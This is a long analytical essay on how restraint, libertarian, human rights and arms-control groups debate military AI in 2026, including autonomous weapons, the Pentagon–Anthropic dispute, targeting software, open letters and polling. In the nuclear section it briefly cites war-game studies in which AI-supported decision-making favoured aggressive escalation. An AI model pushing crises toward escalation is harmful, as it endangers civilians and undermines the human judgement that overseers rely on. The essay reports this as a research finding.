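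Libertarians' opposition to surveillance gives them a separate reason to care about military AI. Palantir's software organises intelligence for the Army, and the company also supplied technology for the first Trump administration's deportation programme. Anduril sells surveillance towers for the Mexican border as well as military drones. A libertarian who has no opinion on autonomous weapons can still object when the government uses the same kind of system to watch people at home. This concern has also allied libertarians with civil liberties groups on the left in congressional votes. For the same reason, libertarians may have found Anthropic's refusal to help with mass domestic surveillance easier to support than its refusal on weapons.

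Other libertarians entered the dispute to protect the company from the government. Cato's brief argued that Anthropic's design choices were protected speech and that the Pentagon had punished the firm for them (Berry, Bennett and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropic v. Department of War*). A person can accept that argument and still support autonomous weapons. A company could also use it to resist safety rules, because if a model's design is speech, a law that tells developers how to train it faces the same constitutional objection as a Pentagon demand to remove its limits.

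This explains why many libertarians who oppose the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic also oppose AI regulation. Responsible Statecraft called Andreessen a prominent libertarian, and the 2024 article attacked his argument against regulation. Hartung counts Andreessen, whose firm invests in Anduril and Shield AI, among the "new-age militarists". Andreessen and Horton both want a smaller state, but Andreessen wants it to buy more weapons from startups, while Horton wants it to fight fewer wars. Lonergan and Jensen combine restraint abroad with light regulation of AI firms at home.

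Treaties divide libertarians from their allies too. Ron Paul, the former congressman and presidential candidate whom many antiwar libertarians admire, repeatedly introduced bills to withdraw the United States from the United Nations. Libertarians like him fear that an international body will acquire power over Americans. Hawks also distrust treaties, but because they expect rivals to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish think tank, argued that the Chinese Communist Party would make sure nobody in China obeyed AI limits, and compared the problem to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles.

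Antiwar.com published *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* (2026), an interview from the progressive site Common Dreams in which Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called for a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Antiwar.com may not endorse her proposal, but a treaty that limited only armies would restrict the state, which libertarians usually want. They would probably object more if inspectors had to examine private companies' software to verify compliance.

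### The reply from those who want to move faster

David Petraeus, the retired general and former CIA director, and Isaac Flanagan base their reply on the front in Ukraine. They wrote in *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) that jamming was cutting the links between operators and machines, and that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." Their argument is a serious objection to requiring a person to approve every strike. It is weaker against restraint advocates, who can accept that it is true in eastern Ukraine and still ask why American troops should fight in a war like that.

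Supporters of faster adoption answer that readiness keeps such wars from starting. According to Toh and Ayoub's *The Business of Military AI* (2026), Palantir's Shyam Sankar blames regulation for the West's loss of deterrence. If he is right, slow adoption could cause the war that Kavanagh wants to avoid. Her argument is about a president tempted to attack, and his is about a rival deciding whether to. Cheap weapons could tempt the president and deter the rival at the same time, so neither argument refutes the other.

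CSIS also makes a moral case for putting robots at the front and moving people back, which restraint advocates have trouble answering. Few of them would send a soldier to do a dangerous job that a machine could do, and an argument that depends on keeping some of a war's casualties visible can sound callous to the soldier's family. Their best answer is probably to make something other than soldiers' deaths the main check on a president, such as a required vote in Congress before a war.

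The National Institute for Public Policy argues that China is behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other AI products are built on, and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Lonergan and Jensen would reply that most Chinese gains do not endanger the United States. Neither side can prove its case in advance, because it depends on how much AI eventually changes the balance of power.

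Officials also have an answer for libertarians who defend Anthropic. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, objected to letting any "BigTech company decide Americans' civil liberties", as The Nation (2026) reported. He has a point that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But Anthropic was declining to sell something the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI on the day it blacklisted Anthropic, Hiebert notes. That helps the libertarian case that no firm was dictating policy, and it also supports Hartung's view that Congress has to set limits on military AI, since the military can quickly replace a company that refuses.

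## What human rights and arms-control groups have written

Human rights groups asked for legal limits on autonomous weapons more than a decade before the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. They focus on what a weapon does to civilians and whether anyone is held accountable for the harm. Arms-control groups worry more about accidents and escalation between armed states. Since the war with Iran, human rights groups have disagreed over software that only suggests targets in a way they have not over autonomous weapons.

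### From *Losing Humanity* to a treaty

On November 19, Human Rights Watch (2012) published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with the Harvard clinic, which asked governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone fielded them. Others had asked for a ban earlier. A post that day on Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, traced the idea to a 2010 meeting in Berlin of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers. Article 36, a British organisation, had suggested an outright ban in April 2012. The post described Human Rights Watch as the most influential organisation to have taken up the cause by then, which fits Carpenter's theory that a campaign grows once a central organisation adopts it.

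The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 two days later. Officials had been drafting it for far longer than that, which rules out influence. Campaigners also thought the directive was stricter than it was. The International Human Rights Clinic's *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* described it as generally prohibiting such weapons for five to ten years, with loopholes.

Stop Killer Robots formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in April 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated it until 2021. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, it is now a registered association in Geneva and receives funding from the city, the canton and a Swiss foundation. It had more than 270 member organisations when it addressed the UN General Assembly in October 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), and it now lists more than 300, in over 75 countries. Twelve of them run it through a steering committee,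 including Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Privacy International, the Dutch peace group PAX, the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International and several veterans of the landmine campaign. No restraint or libertarian think tank sits on the committee. The coalition is broad in geography and religion, but it is not unusual, because its leading members already agreed about weapons.

Since 2012 the Stop Killer Robots campaign has widened the set of weapons it wants a treaty to cover but narrowed the set it wants to ban. While Human Rights Watch still coordinated the campaign, its demand had already become a treaty to "prohibit or restrict" lethal autonomous weapons. The current proposal, in *Our policies*, covers every weapon that uses sensors to determine what it will hit, and exactly when and where, after a person has activated it. The campaign would ban such a weapon if people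 cannot keep meaningful control of it, for instance because they cannot limit how long or where it operates, or if it targets human beings, even under human control. All other weapons covered by the treaty would be legal under rules requiring users to understand the weapon and the place where they use it.

The campaign's policy is less restrictive than the phrase "meaningful human control" suggests. The drone that searches a valley for armoured vehicles for forty minutes targets machines, in a limited area and for a limited time. If the commander understood its software and knew the valley, the policy might allow the attack even though nobody approved that particular shot. Campaigners who want a person to decide each use of force would object, and so might those who count the crew inside the vehicle as the target.

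Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic want states to negotiate a treaty in a forum that decides by vote, and they count at least 129 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots asked governments to open those negotiations at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. In August the United Nations and the ICRC repeated a joint appeal for bans and restrictions, but not a blanket ban, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

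### Civilians, accountability and dignity

*Losing Humanity* gives an example that people still use to explain why machines may fail to distinguish civilians from fighters. A frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier might recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register two armed individuals and a person running towards it.

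Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), again written with the Harvard clinic, made the same argument with evidence from software that armies already use. Some targeting tools rely on mobile phone data, which cannot give a precise location or identify who is holding the phone. Others look for people who resemble known fighters. Military records mostly describe men in combat roles, so a system trained on them may mistake young male civilians for combatants. The organisations also cited tests of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. The error rate for light-skinned men was at most 0.8 percent, while for darker-skinned women it was above 20 percent in one system and above 34 percent in the other two. These tests show that software can be less accurate for some groups than for others, but they do not predict a weapon's error rates because the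 systems were civilian products doing a different and easier task.

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. If one kills a civilian, a prosecutor would struggle to convict an operator who could not have predicted what the software would do, and a family that sued the developer would meet other legal obstacles. Two staff members of the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), a nonprofit that works to reduce civilian casualties, wrote in Just Security that the law is clear that people remain responsible, but that AI makes it harder to establish which person went wrong. In their view, good records could close much of the gap, but if Human Rights Watch is right, even perfect records might leave nobody to convict.

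The dignity argument is the most ambitious of the three because it does not depend on machines making mistakes. Human Rights Watch holds that a killing respects human dignity only if whoever decides on it understands the value of a life. A weapon that reduces people to data points cannot understand this, however accurate it is. Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025) denied that any algorithm is "capable of recognizing a human as a human being". This is why the campaign wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, even when a human supervises the weapon.

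War already kills people whom nobody considered as individuals, which is a difficulty for the campaigners' argument. An artillery crew shelling a trench ten miles away knows nothing about the men in it. Campaigners can answer that someone on the crew still decided to fire and has to live with it, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has also made a decision. The argument is stronger for the police, who are supposed to kill only as a last resort and can often talk to a suspect first. A UN committee has said that fully autonomous weapons must never be used to police a demonstration. Human Rights Watch based its 2025 report on human rights law partly because that law applies in peacetime, which the treaty talks in Geneva had mostly neglected.

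### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal site Lawfare, replied to *Losing Humanity* within two weeks. Wittes (2012), in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*, argued that a complete ban makes sense only if, in every situation, machines would endanger civilians more than people do. If machines were better in even a few situations, a ban would guarantee civilian deaths that technology could have prevented. He accepted for the sake of argument that a robot would never understand the frightened mother in the report's example. But he wrote that an underwater weapon that hunted military submarines would still put almost no civilians at risk, and that Israel's Iron Dome might protect civilians better if nobody had to approve its shots.

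He claimed only that nobody could know in advance whether robots would be safer. Human Rights Watch had conceded that there was "some merit" to the point that machines do not feel fear or rage, but answered that they do not feel compassion either.

Two American accidents support opposite sides of the debate over military AI. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Its Aegis computer had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, but crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported that it was descending towards them. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries operating largely automatically misidentified a British jet and an American jet as missiles. The batteries' crews trusted the software, and three airmen died.

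The campaign's current policy gives Wittes much of what he wanted. It would probably allow both a submarine hunter and a missile defence system, subject to rules. Wittes and the campaign still disagree about his third example, a robot that attacks uniformed soldiers approaching American positions in a war between states. The campaign would ban it even if it never hit a civilian, so the disagreement is about dignity rather than accuracy.

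More recently, the reply has shifted to software that helps people see civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* described a tool that detects civilians passing through an area who might otherwise go unnoticed. A targeting officer can confirm or reject each detection before checking a strike for likely harm. The Intercept (2026) reported that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre had used Maven to develop a similar tool, which an official called a "better layer of protection". Such detections help only if someone has the time and authority to act on them, and the same article reported that the Pentagon had slashed the centre's staff.

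Reliable comparisons between people and software are scarce. CIVIC's staff cite early tests in which Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow, while human analysts were correct 84 percent of the time. Those tests are weak evidence of Maven's current accuracy because they predate the models that the military used against Iran. Tanks are also easier to tell apart than people.

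A strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab in February 2026 killed at least 168 people, according to the Friends Committee on National Legislation's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), which cited early reporting that overreliance on AI might be partly to blame. CIVIC's staff cite later reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If that is right, the school was hit even though people had the information and the final say. That would weaken the argument of anyone who trusts human approval alone to protect civilians, whether they want more AI or less.

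### Speed, accidents and nuclear weapons

Arms-control groups worry about what happens when two armed states both rely on fast machines. In a 2023 report for the Arms Control Association, Michael Klare argued that autonomous weapons and automated decisions could give leaders less time to think and blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. For example, swarms of drones able to track missile submarines or mobile launchers might convince a government that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. The government might then fire first, even if the drones' owner had not planned to attack its nuclear forces.

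The Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, has taken up the question of AI in nuclear command after decades of work on nuclear accidents. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm because he doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles, a consideration the system did not take into account. He was right, as sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

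The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop on any nuclear launch, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither commitment keeps AI out of the warning systems and advice that a president would rely on, with perhaps ten minutes to decide, so the problem with targeting software arises here too, with far higher stakes.

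In an article for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, Peter Quaranto cited a study of war games in which AI-supported decision-making favoured aggressive escalation. Such games are weak evidence about real crises, since nothing is at stake and a different model might behave differently, but they undermine the assumption that software would be calmer than a frightened leader.

Quaranto wants a treaty but suggests that governments unwilling to sign one could start with voluntary national or bilateral safeguards. This approach is common in arms control because rivals can both want to avoid accidents even if neither cares about the other's civilians. Human rights campaigners have less patience with voluntary measures. At a summit on responsible military AI in Spain, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments that the "unenforceable guidelines" expected from the meeting were not enough.

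Human rights and arms-control groups still use each other's work. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) relied partly on reporting in *Arms Control Today* to describe how American forces reportedly used Maven and Anthropic's Claude to pick targets and munitions in Iran.

### Rules for targeting software, or a halt

On June 16, 2026, Amnesty International's American section published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, signed by many organisations and individuals. The signatories included Access Now, European Digital Rights and Stop Killer Robots, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*. They rejected the idea that a "human in the loop" or limits built into AI models could currently prevent the harm from faster, AI-assisted targeting, and feared that such fixes would make the practice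 seem normal. They asked states to stop using AI in targeting, and companies to refuse contracts with armed forces that may be violating international law.

In its briefing for UN talks that month, Human Rights Watch asked for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It argued that the law of war requires armies to take every feasible precaution, and that an army that chooses software that leaves no time for precautions cannot use the lack of time as an excuse. The briefing cited reporting by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* that intelligence officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom Lavender proposed as a target, often confirming only that the person was male.

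The American figures are harder to interpret. One officer reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have had 86 seconds for each, but the United States has many officers, and the total does not show how long any of them spent on a target. An army that added reviewers as fast as it added targets could keep the time per target the same, so Human Rights Watch asks states to disclose how they use AI, as well as asking them to stop.

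Sarah Wilbanks and John Ramming Chappell of CIVIC called the military AI bills that senators introduced in May and June a serious effort and said several provisions were important steps. They listed rules on testing, training and incident reporting among the gains. Some of the bills let the Pentagon waive limits or delay reports to Congress, and the two preferred a version without a waiver. They also criticised the bills for ignoring the pace of strikes and not requiring an assessment of the harm AI might do to civilians.

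They also thought some uses of AI add few risks, such as when an analyst uses it to sort satellite images and then checks the results. It is unclear whether Human Rights Watch's moratorium would forbid this, since an image that led to a strike could be called part of the strike's "basis".

Like CIVIC, a Just Security article on Iran and Anthropic took a practical approach, calling for better data on where civilians live and move. Without that data, it argued, military AI would reinforce existing blind spots. Privacy campaigners might hesitate to support this, because an army that maps civilians to spare them collects much the same data as one searching for someone among them.

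An organisation can be on both sides of the split. The Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby, has joined Stop Killer Robots and is also lobbying Congress for "responsible regulations and guardrails". Lobbyists have to ask for something a committee might accept. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, calls for setting those guardrails through the defense authorization act.

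The groups disagree partly about whether armies should use the software before rules are in place. The joint statement's signatories limit their position with the words "at present". Human Rights Watch wants a moratorium until armies meet conditions such as keeping the number and speed of decisions within what users can handle. CIVIC would write rules while the software is in use. The landmine campaign gives some support to each approach. Campaigners who refused exceptions won a treaty that the United States never joined, while veterans who worked with a willing senator won a limited American moratorium on landmine exports.

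### The four camps compared

In the table, *thin* marks a position that rests on one or two writers or on inference from the camp's general outlook.

| Question | Restraint advocates | Libertarians | Human rights groups | Arms-control groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or regulate autonomous weapons? | Warn against removing people; some want autonomous drones to defend Taiwan | No common position (*thin*) | Ban those that target people or escape meaningful control; regulate the rest | Negotiated or national limits |
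| AI in nuclear launch? | Probably opposed (*thin*) | Probably opposed (*thin*) | Opposed, by implication (*thin*) | A person must decide; concern about AI in warning and advice too |
| Decision-support systems? | Distrust the promises; no call for a halt | Blame the war more than the software (*thin*) | Split between a halt and tighter rules | Concerned about speed; remedy unclear (*thin*) |
| Domestic surveillance? | Probably opposed (*thin*) | Strongly opposed | Strongly opposed | Seldom central (*thin*) |
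| A binding treaty? | No common position (*thin*) | Divided; many distrust the UN | Yes, even without the major powers' consent | Yes, with voluntary steps in the meantime |
| Regulating AI companies? | Disclosure by investors, limits on hiring officials | Mostly opposed | Yes, including a duty to refuse some contracts | Focus on governments (*thin*) |

All four camps could probably support a rule that a person must decide any nuclear launch. Three of those positions are inferences, but it is hard to imagine anyone in those camps objecting. The government also says it agrees, so passing the rule would be weak evidence that a coalition had changed anything. The camps could probably also agree that the Pentagon should tell Congress more about how it uses AI. Hartung and Abou-Elias complained that the January memo left too little time for oversight, and human rights groups want disclosure for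 their own reasons.

Libertarians and human rights groups have the most in common on surveillance. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* points out that anyone's personal data could be used to train a weapon. Human Rights Watch expects that building and testing AI weapons would require mass surveillance.

A treaty would probably divide the camps soonest, since many libertarians distrust the UN and restraint advocates have no shared position on it. Taiwan may be less divisive than it first appears. The campaign's policy would ban drones that hunted soldiers on the beaches, but it could allow drones that attacked only warships in a narrow strait, provided their users kept meaningful control. A restraint advocate who wants the anti-ship drones therefore need not reject the whole treaty.

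The sharpest conflict is over companies. Libertarians defended Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon. The joint statement quoted the company's admission that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but also listed Claude among the systems that reportedly supported the attacks on Iran. Amnesty wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI about their human rights policies, and only OpenAI had replied by the time Amnesty published the statement.

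## Joint declarations and open letters

Signing a joint text requires little of the signer, so a signature is weaker evidence of commitment than a vote or a resignation. But the text records what each signer agreed to, and anyone can compare its wording with the signers' later actions and with what Congress wrote.

### The 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, organised three of the best-known texts. The first was its *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), announced at an AI conference that July. It asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", so it did not cover defensive systems. It mainly argued that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so if one major power built them, they would soon be cheap everywhere and would reach terrorists and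 warlords. The signers accepted that machines could spare soldiers' lives but worried, as Kavanagh later did, that they would make wars easier to start.

The open letter on autonomous weapons from the Future of Life Institute (2015) had 20,171 signers in an early count, including 2,981 AI or robotics researchers. The total later passed 34,000. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it.

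The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) asked more of its signers, who promised not to take part in building, selling or using lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone who did. When the pledge was launched, the Future of Life Institute (2018) counted more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, and 2,400 individuals as signers. Musk, who sat on the institute's board at the time according to Meyer's *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* (2018), signed again, as did Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, expected the pledge to work by shaming companies that built such weapons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global AI experts sign agreement aimed at avoiding dangers of artificial intelligence*.

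Shame has had mixed results in holding signatories to their pledges. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* reported that two of Musk's companies, SpaceX and xAI, had entered a secretive contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken commands. Later phases include finding and attacking targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Entering did not necessarily break Musk's pledge not to support autonomous weapons, because a swarm that attacked only what an operator named might not count as one, but it is still hard to square with that promise.

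Google's case is less clear. In late April it agreed to let the Defense Department use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, 2026). The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reported that the contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were only advisory, and that more than 580 employees had urged the company to refuse. But Google had quit the drone contest in February after an internal ethics review. The pledge may have influenced that review, though Google had other reasons to worry about its staff and reputation.

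A former DeepMind researcher who resigned over the contract wrote in Transformer that Dean had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The researcher had also wanted Dean to threaten to quit, but guessed that he never did. In August the researcher added a note to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) saying that Dean had since left Google, "honoring his pledge". Dean left after Google had signed the contract, and the explanation for his departure is the researcher's interpretation.

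Governments' endorsements have been no more reliable. The pledge's web page lists China among thirty states that backed a ban, but Hiebert cites Chinese procurement records for prototypes of AI that can identify and strike targets.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In January 2026, about 90 people went to a meeting at a Marriott in New Orleans without knowing who else would be there. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives and people who had drafted Bernie Sanders to run for president. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, had invited them. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it.

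Nguyen placed the meeting in early January, but the draft text, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), dates it January 26 to 28. The draft includes biographies of attendees, among them two Heritage Foundation staff and the head of analytics at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

The institute invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its futures programme, called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen companies dominate other meetings through their size and money. Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis had endorsed the institute's previous principles, in 2017. In Yandle's terms, the organisers built a coalition of Baptists and kept the bootleggers out. That makes the signers' motives easier to trust, but under his theory they will struggle to get a lasting rule without a business that gains from it.

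The institute published the declaration on March 4. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, counted 33 principles, while AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reported 34, probably because the draft listed one twice. Signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; the consumer advocate Ralph Nader; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and Randi Weingarten, head of the American Federation of Teachers. Ben Cumming, the institute's spokesman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

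The final text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes a principle headed "Meaningful Human Control", under which people should be able to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". Another rules out AI designed to be able to "control weapons of mass destruction". The declaration does not mention autonomous weapons, targeting software or the armed forces, although it appeared within days of Hegseth's clash with Anthropic.

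Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, told Nguyen that the participants quickly agreed that AI alone should not run lethal weapons. It is unclear why this point never became a principle, but disagreement does not seem to be the reason. Even the least popular principle won approval from 94 percent of the participants.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* makes some specific demands, such as criminal penalties for executives whose prohibited products target children and a ban on legal personhood for AI. On war, though, its principles seem too vague to divide its broad coalition. One lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and the commander who sent the drone into the valley had chosen to delegate. Another requires that people be able to override the system, which nobody could do once jamming cut the link. A supporter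 and an opponent of that attack could both sign the declaration. Signatories also commit themselves only to "the spirit" of the principles.

Weingarten answered that a movement has to "start with a statement of principles". She said her union could press lawmakers about children's safety by itself, but lawmakers would be more nervous if it came with other unions, religious groups and some of its usual opponents. Javorsky kept hearing at the meeting that people would not have "the luxury" of debating their other differences if they got AI wrong. These replies are good on children's safety, where the declaration gives lawmakers several definite proposals, but weaker on weapons, where it gives none. AFP reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House had the opposite complaint, calling the institute's work "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

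### Who signed, who did not, and who paid

Quincy, Defense Priorities and Cato did not sign, and no individual signer lists any of them as an employer. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and the Arms Control Association are also missing from the list, as are Heritage and the ACLU, although staff from both were in New Orleans. Progressive Democrats of America is probably the closest to a restraint group on the list. The arms control signers are mainly individuals, such as Beatrice Fihn, who led the international campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and a policy specialist from the Federation of American Scientists.

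The groups that did not sign were not necessarily opponents, and some may never have been asked. Cato would probably have objected to the principles on developers' liability in any case. But the broadest AI coalition of 2026 was made up of unions, churches, parents' groups and AI safety organisations rather than the four camps that argue about military AI, and most of its members had other reasons to sign.

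The Future of Life Institute organised and hosted the meeting, wrote the preamble, and was spending up to $8 million on a related advertising campaign in five states. About twenty of the individual signers are its staff or co-founders. It is also the largest single funder of Pause AI, another signer, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The number of signing organisations has grown from just over 40 at the launch to around 300, but that includes duplicates and some very small businesses, one of them a travel agent's. The total is therefore weak evidence of independent support, though this does not cast doubt on Bannon or Weingarten, who had their own followings and did not need the institute.

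### The faith leaders' letter

On April 17, twenty religious figures and scholars wrote to the leaders of both Armed Services Committees. They asked for a law requiring a person to examine each AI-recommended target, confirm that striking it would comply with the rules of war, and give "clear, affirmative authorization" before any attack. They said the law could make exceptions for emergencies and for missile defence, where delay is dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, released the letter.

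This would cover decision-support systems as well as autonomous weapons and would forbid the drone attack in the valley. It would not have satisfied the signers of Amnesty's joint statement, who two months later asked for a halt.

Rocco's *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* called the group a diverse coalition. It included six rabbis, a Catholic monsignor, two leaders of Mormon Women for Ethical Government and two from a Buddhist initiative on AI, but no imam and no head of a large denomination. At least seven of the twenty also signed the Pro-Human declaration, and one of them works for the Future of Life Institute. As Van Dyke and Amos would expect, people who already knew one another found it easier to act together again.

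The conservative Christians who signed the March declaration, including Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Johnnie Moore, of the Congress of Christian Leaders, did not sign the April letter asking Congress to restrict autonomous weapons. Bannon and Beck also signed only the declaration, which does not mention autonomous weapons. Their signatures are therefore no evidence that the religious or populist right supports a legal limit on these weapons.

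### The Pope, the vice president and the June letter

Pope Leo XIV had more influence on Republicans than the letter's signers could expect to have. The Holy See had backed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2018, and Leo had warned that some such systems were moving "practically beyond any human reach to govern them", according to Newswav's *JD Vance chest bumps graduating air force cadets*. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (a pope's formal letter on church teaching), dated May 15, asked governments and others to "disarm" AI and keep it from dominating humanity. Catholic theologians also filed a brief in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon.

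Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, took up the theme on May 28 at the Air Force Academy in Colorado. Air Force Times' *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision-making to AI* (2026) reported that he cited the encyclical and asked the new officers to be "jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". He said that for future wars to honour their ancestors' morals, "decisions over life and death must be made by humans and not machines."

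The speech counts at the first level of influence because a senior official took a public position on the issue. Vance's reference to the encyclical is fair evidence that the Pope had some influence on the speech, though politicians also like to cite popular allies. Vance did not call for a ban or a new law in the remarks the press reported, and he described American lethality as "amazing and necessary", according to The Gazette (2026). Pentagon officials could agree with everything he said, because under Directive 3000.09 a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has made a human decision. Eight days after the speech, Trump ordered the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

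Campaigners immediately used the speech in a letter to the committees, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and sent on June 3, the day before the House committee was due to amend its defense bill. The letter came from Brad Carson, the group's president and a former general counsel of the Army; Mark Beall, who heads The AI Policy Network and once directed AI policy at the Pentagon; and Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI. They quoted Vance's sentence and urged Congress to write the principle into law. At a minimum, they wanted a human operator to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment", rather than rubber-stamp a machine's recommendation.

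Americans for Responsible Innovation's press release, *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*, described Vance as calling for "greater restrictions" on AI in autonomous weapons, which overstates what he said. He had told officers to keep making their own decisions, and the letter turned this into a rule binding the Pentagon. This was clever because Republicans could support the rule by agreeing with their own vice president.

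The wording of the later bills shows little sign of either letter. Senators introduced some of their military AI bills in May, before the June letter existed. The rules in the Senate committee's draft concern human judgment over the use of force, which is the Pentagon's wording, not the letters'. The June letter's most distinctive demand was enough time to judge each target, and CIVIC's staff criticised the senators' bills for ignoring the pace of strikes. Some of the bills also contain waivers, which the April signers had complained about.

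The letters, or more likely the speech, may still have made it safer for Republicans to accept language from Democrats, much as the retired generals' letter probably helped Clinton on landmines. This is a guess, because the Senate committee worked mostly in private.

### The Rome declaration

The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration and adopted that July, deals mainly with nuclear weapons. According to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and clergy, met at the Pope's summer residence from July 14 to 16. Unlike the New Orleans organisers, they included AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also heard talks on AI in conventional forces, but the declaration contains no demand about conventional autonomous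 weapons.

Its participants agreed that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, which Biden and Xi had already accepted in 2024. They also asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, so that people keep meaningful control. Such a treaty would be new, but each government could claim that its own systems were not reckless.

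Other parts of the declaration make greater demands, calling on the nuclear powers to review how AI could manipulate their forces, give leaders more time to decide, and give up postures that rely on launching as soon as a warning arrives. Those steps would address the Petrov problem, in which a person has the final say but only minutes to use it. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration "a useful starting point" whose practical value would depend on governments turning it into rules.

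## Surveys and experiments on public opinion

Campaigners who write to Congress often say that the public agrees with them. Large majorities of Republicans and Democrats do want a person to decide when a weapon kills. But support for limits shrinks when pollsters mention China, and the parties split over whether Anthropic or Hegseth was right.

### Agreement on the principle

For years the campaigners' main evidence came from Ipsos, which polled for Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign. In December 2018 Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and 61 percent opposed using them in war. Two years later, 62 percent opposed it across 28 countries. About two-thirds of the opponents in the first poll said that such weapons would cross a moral line, and just over half said that the weapons would be unaccountable.

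Recent American polls have found larger majorities, partly because their questions are easier to agree with. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, hired Morning Consult to survey 1,976 adults on February 25, 2026, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 percent of respondents, including 81 percent in each party, said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force.

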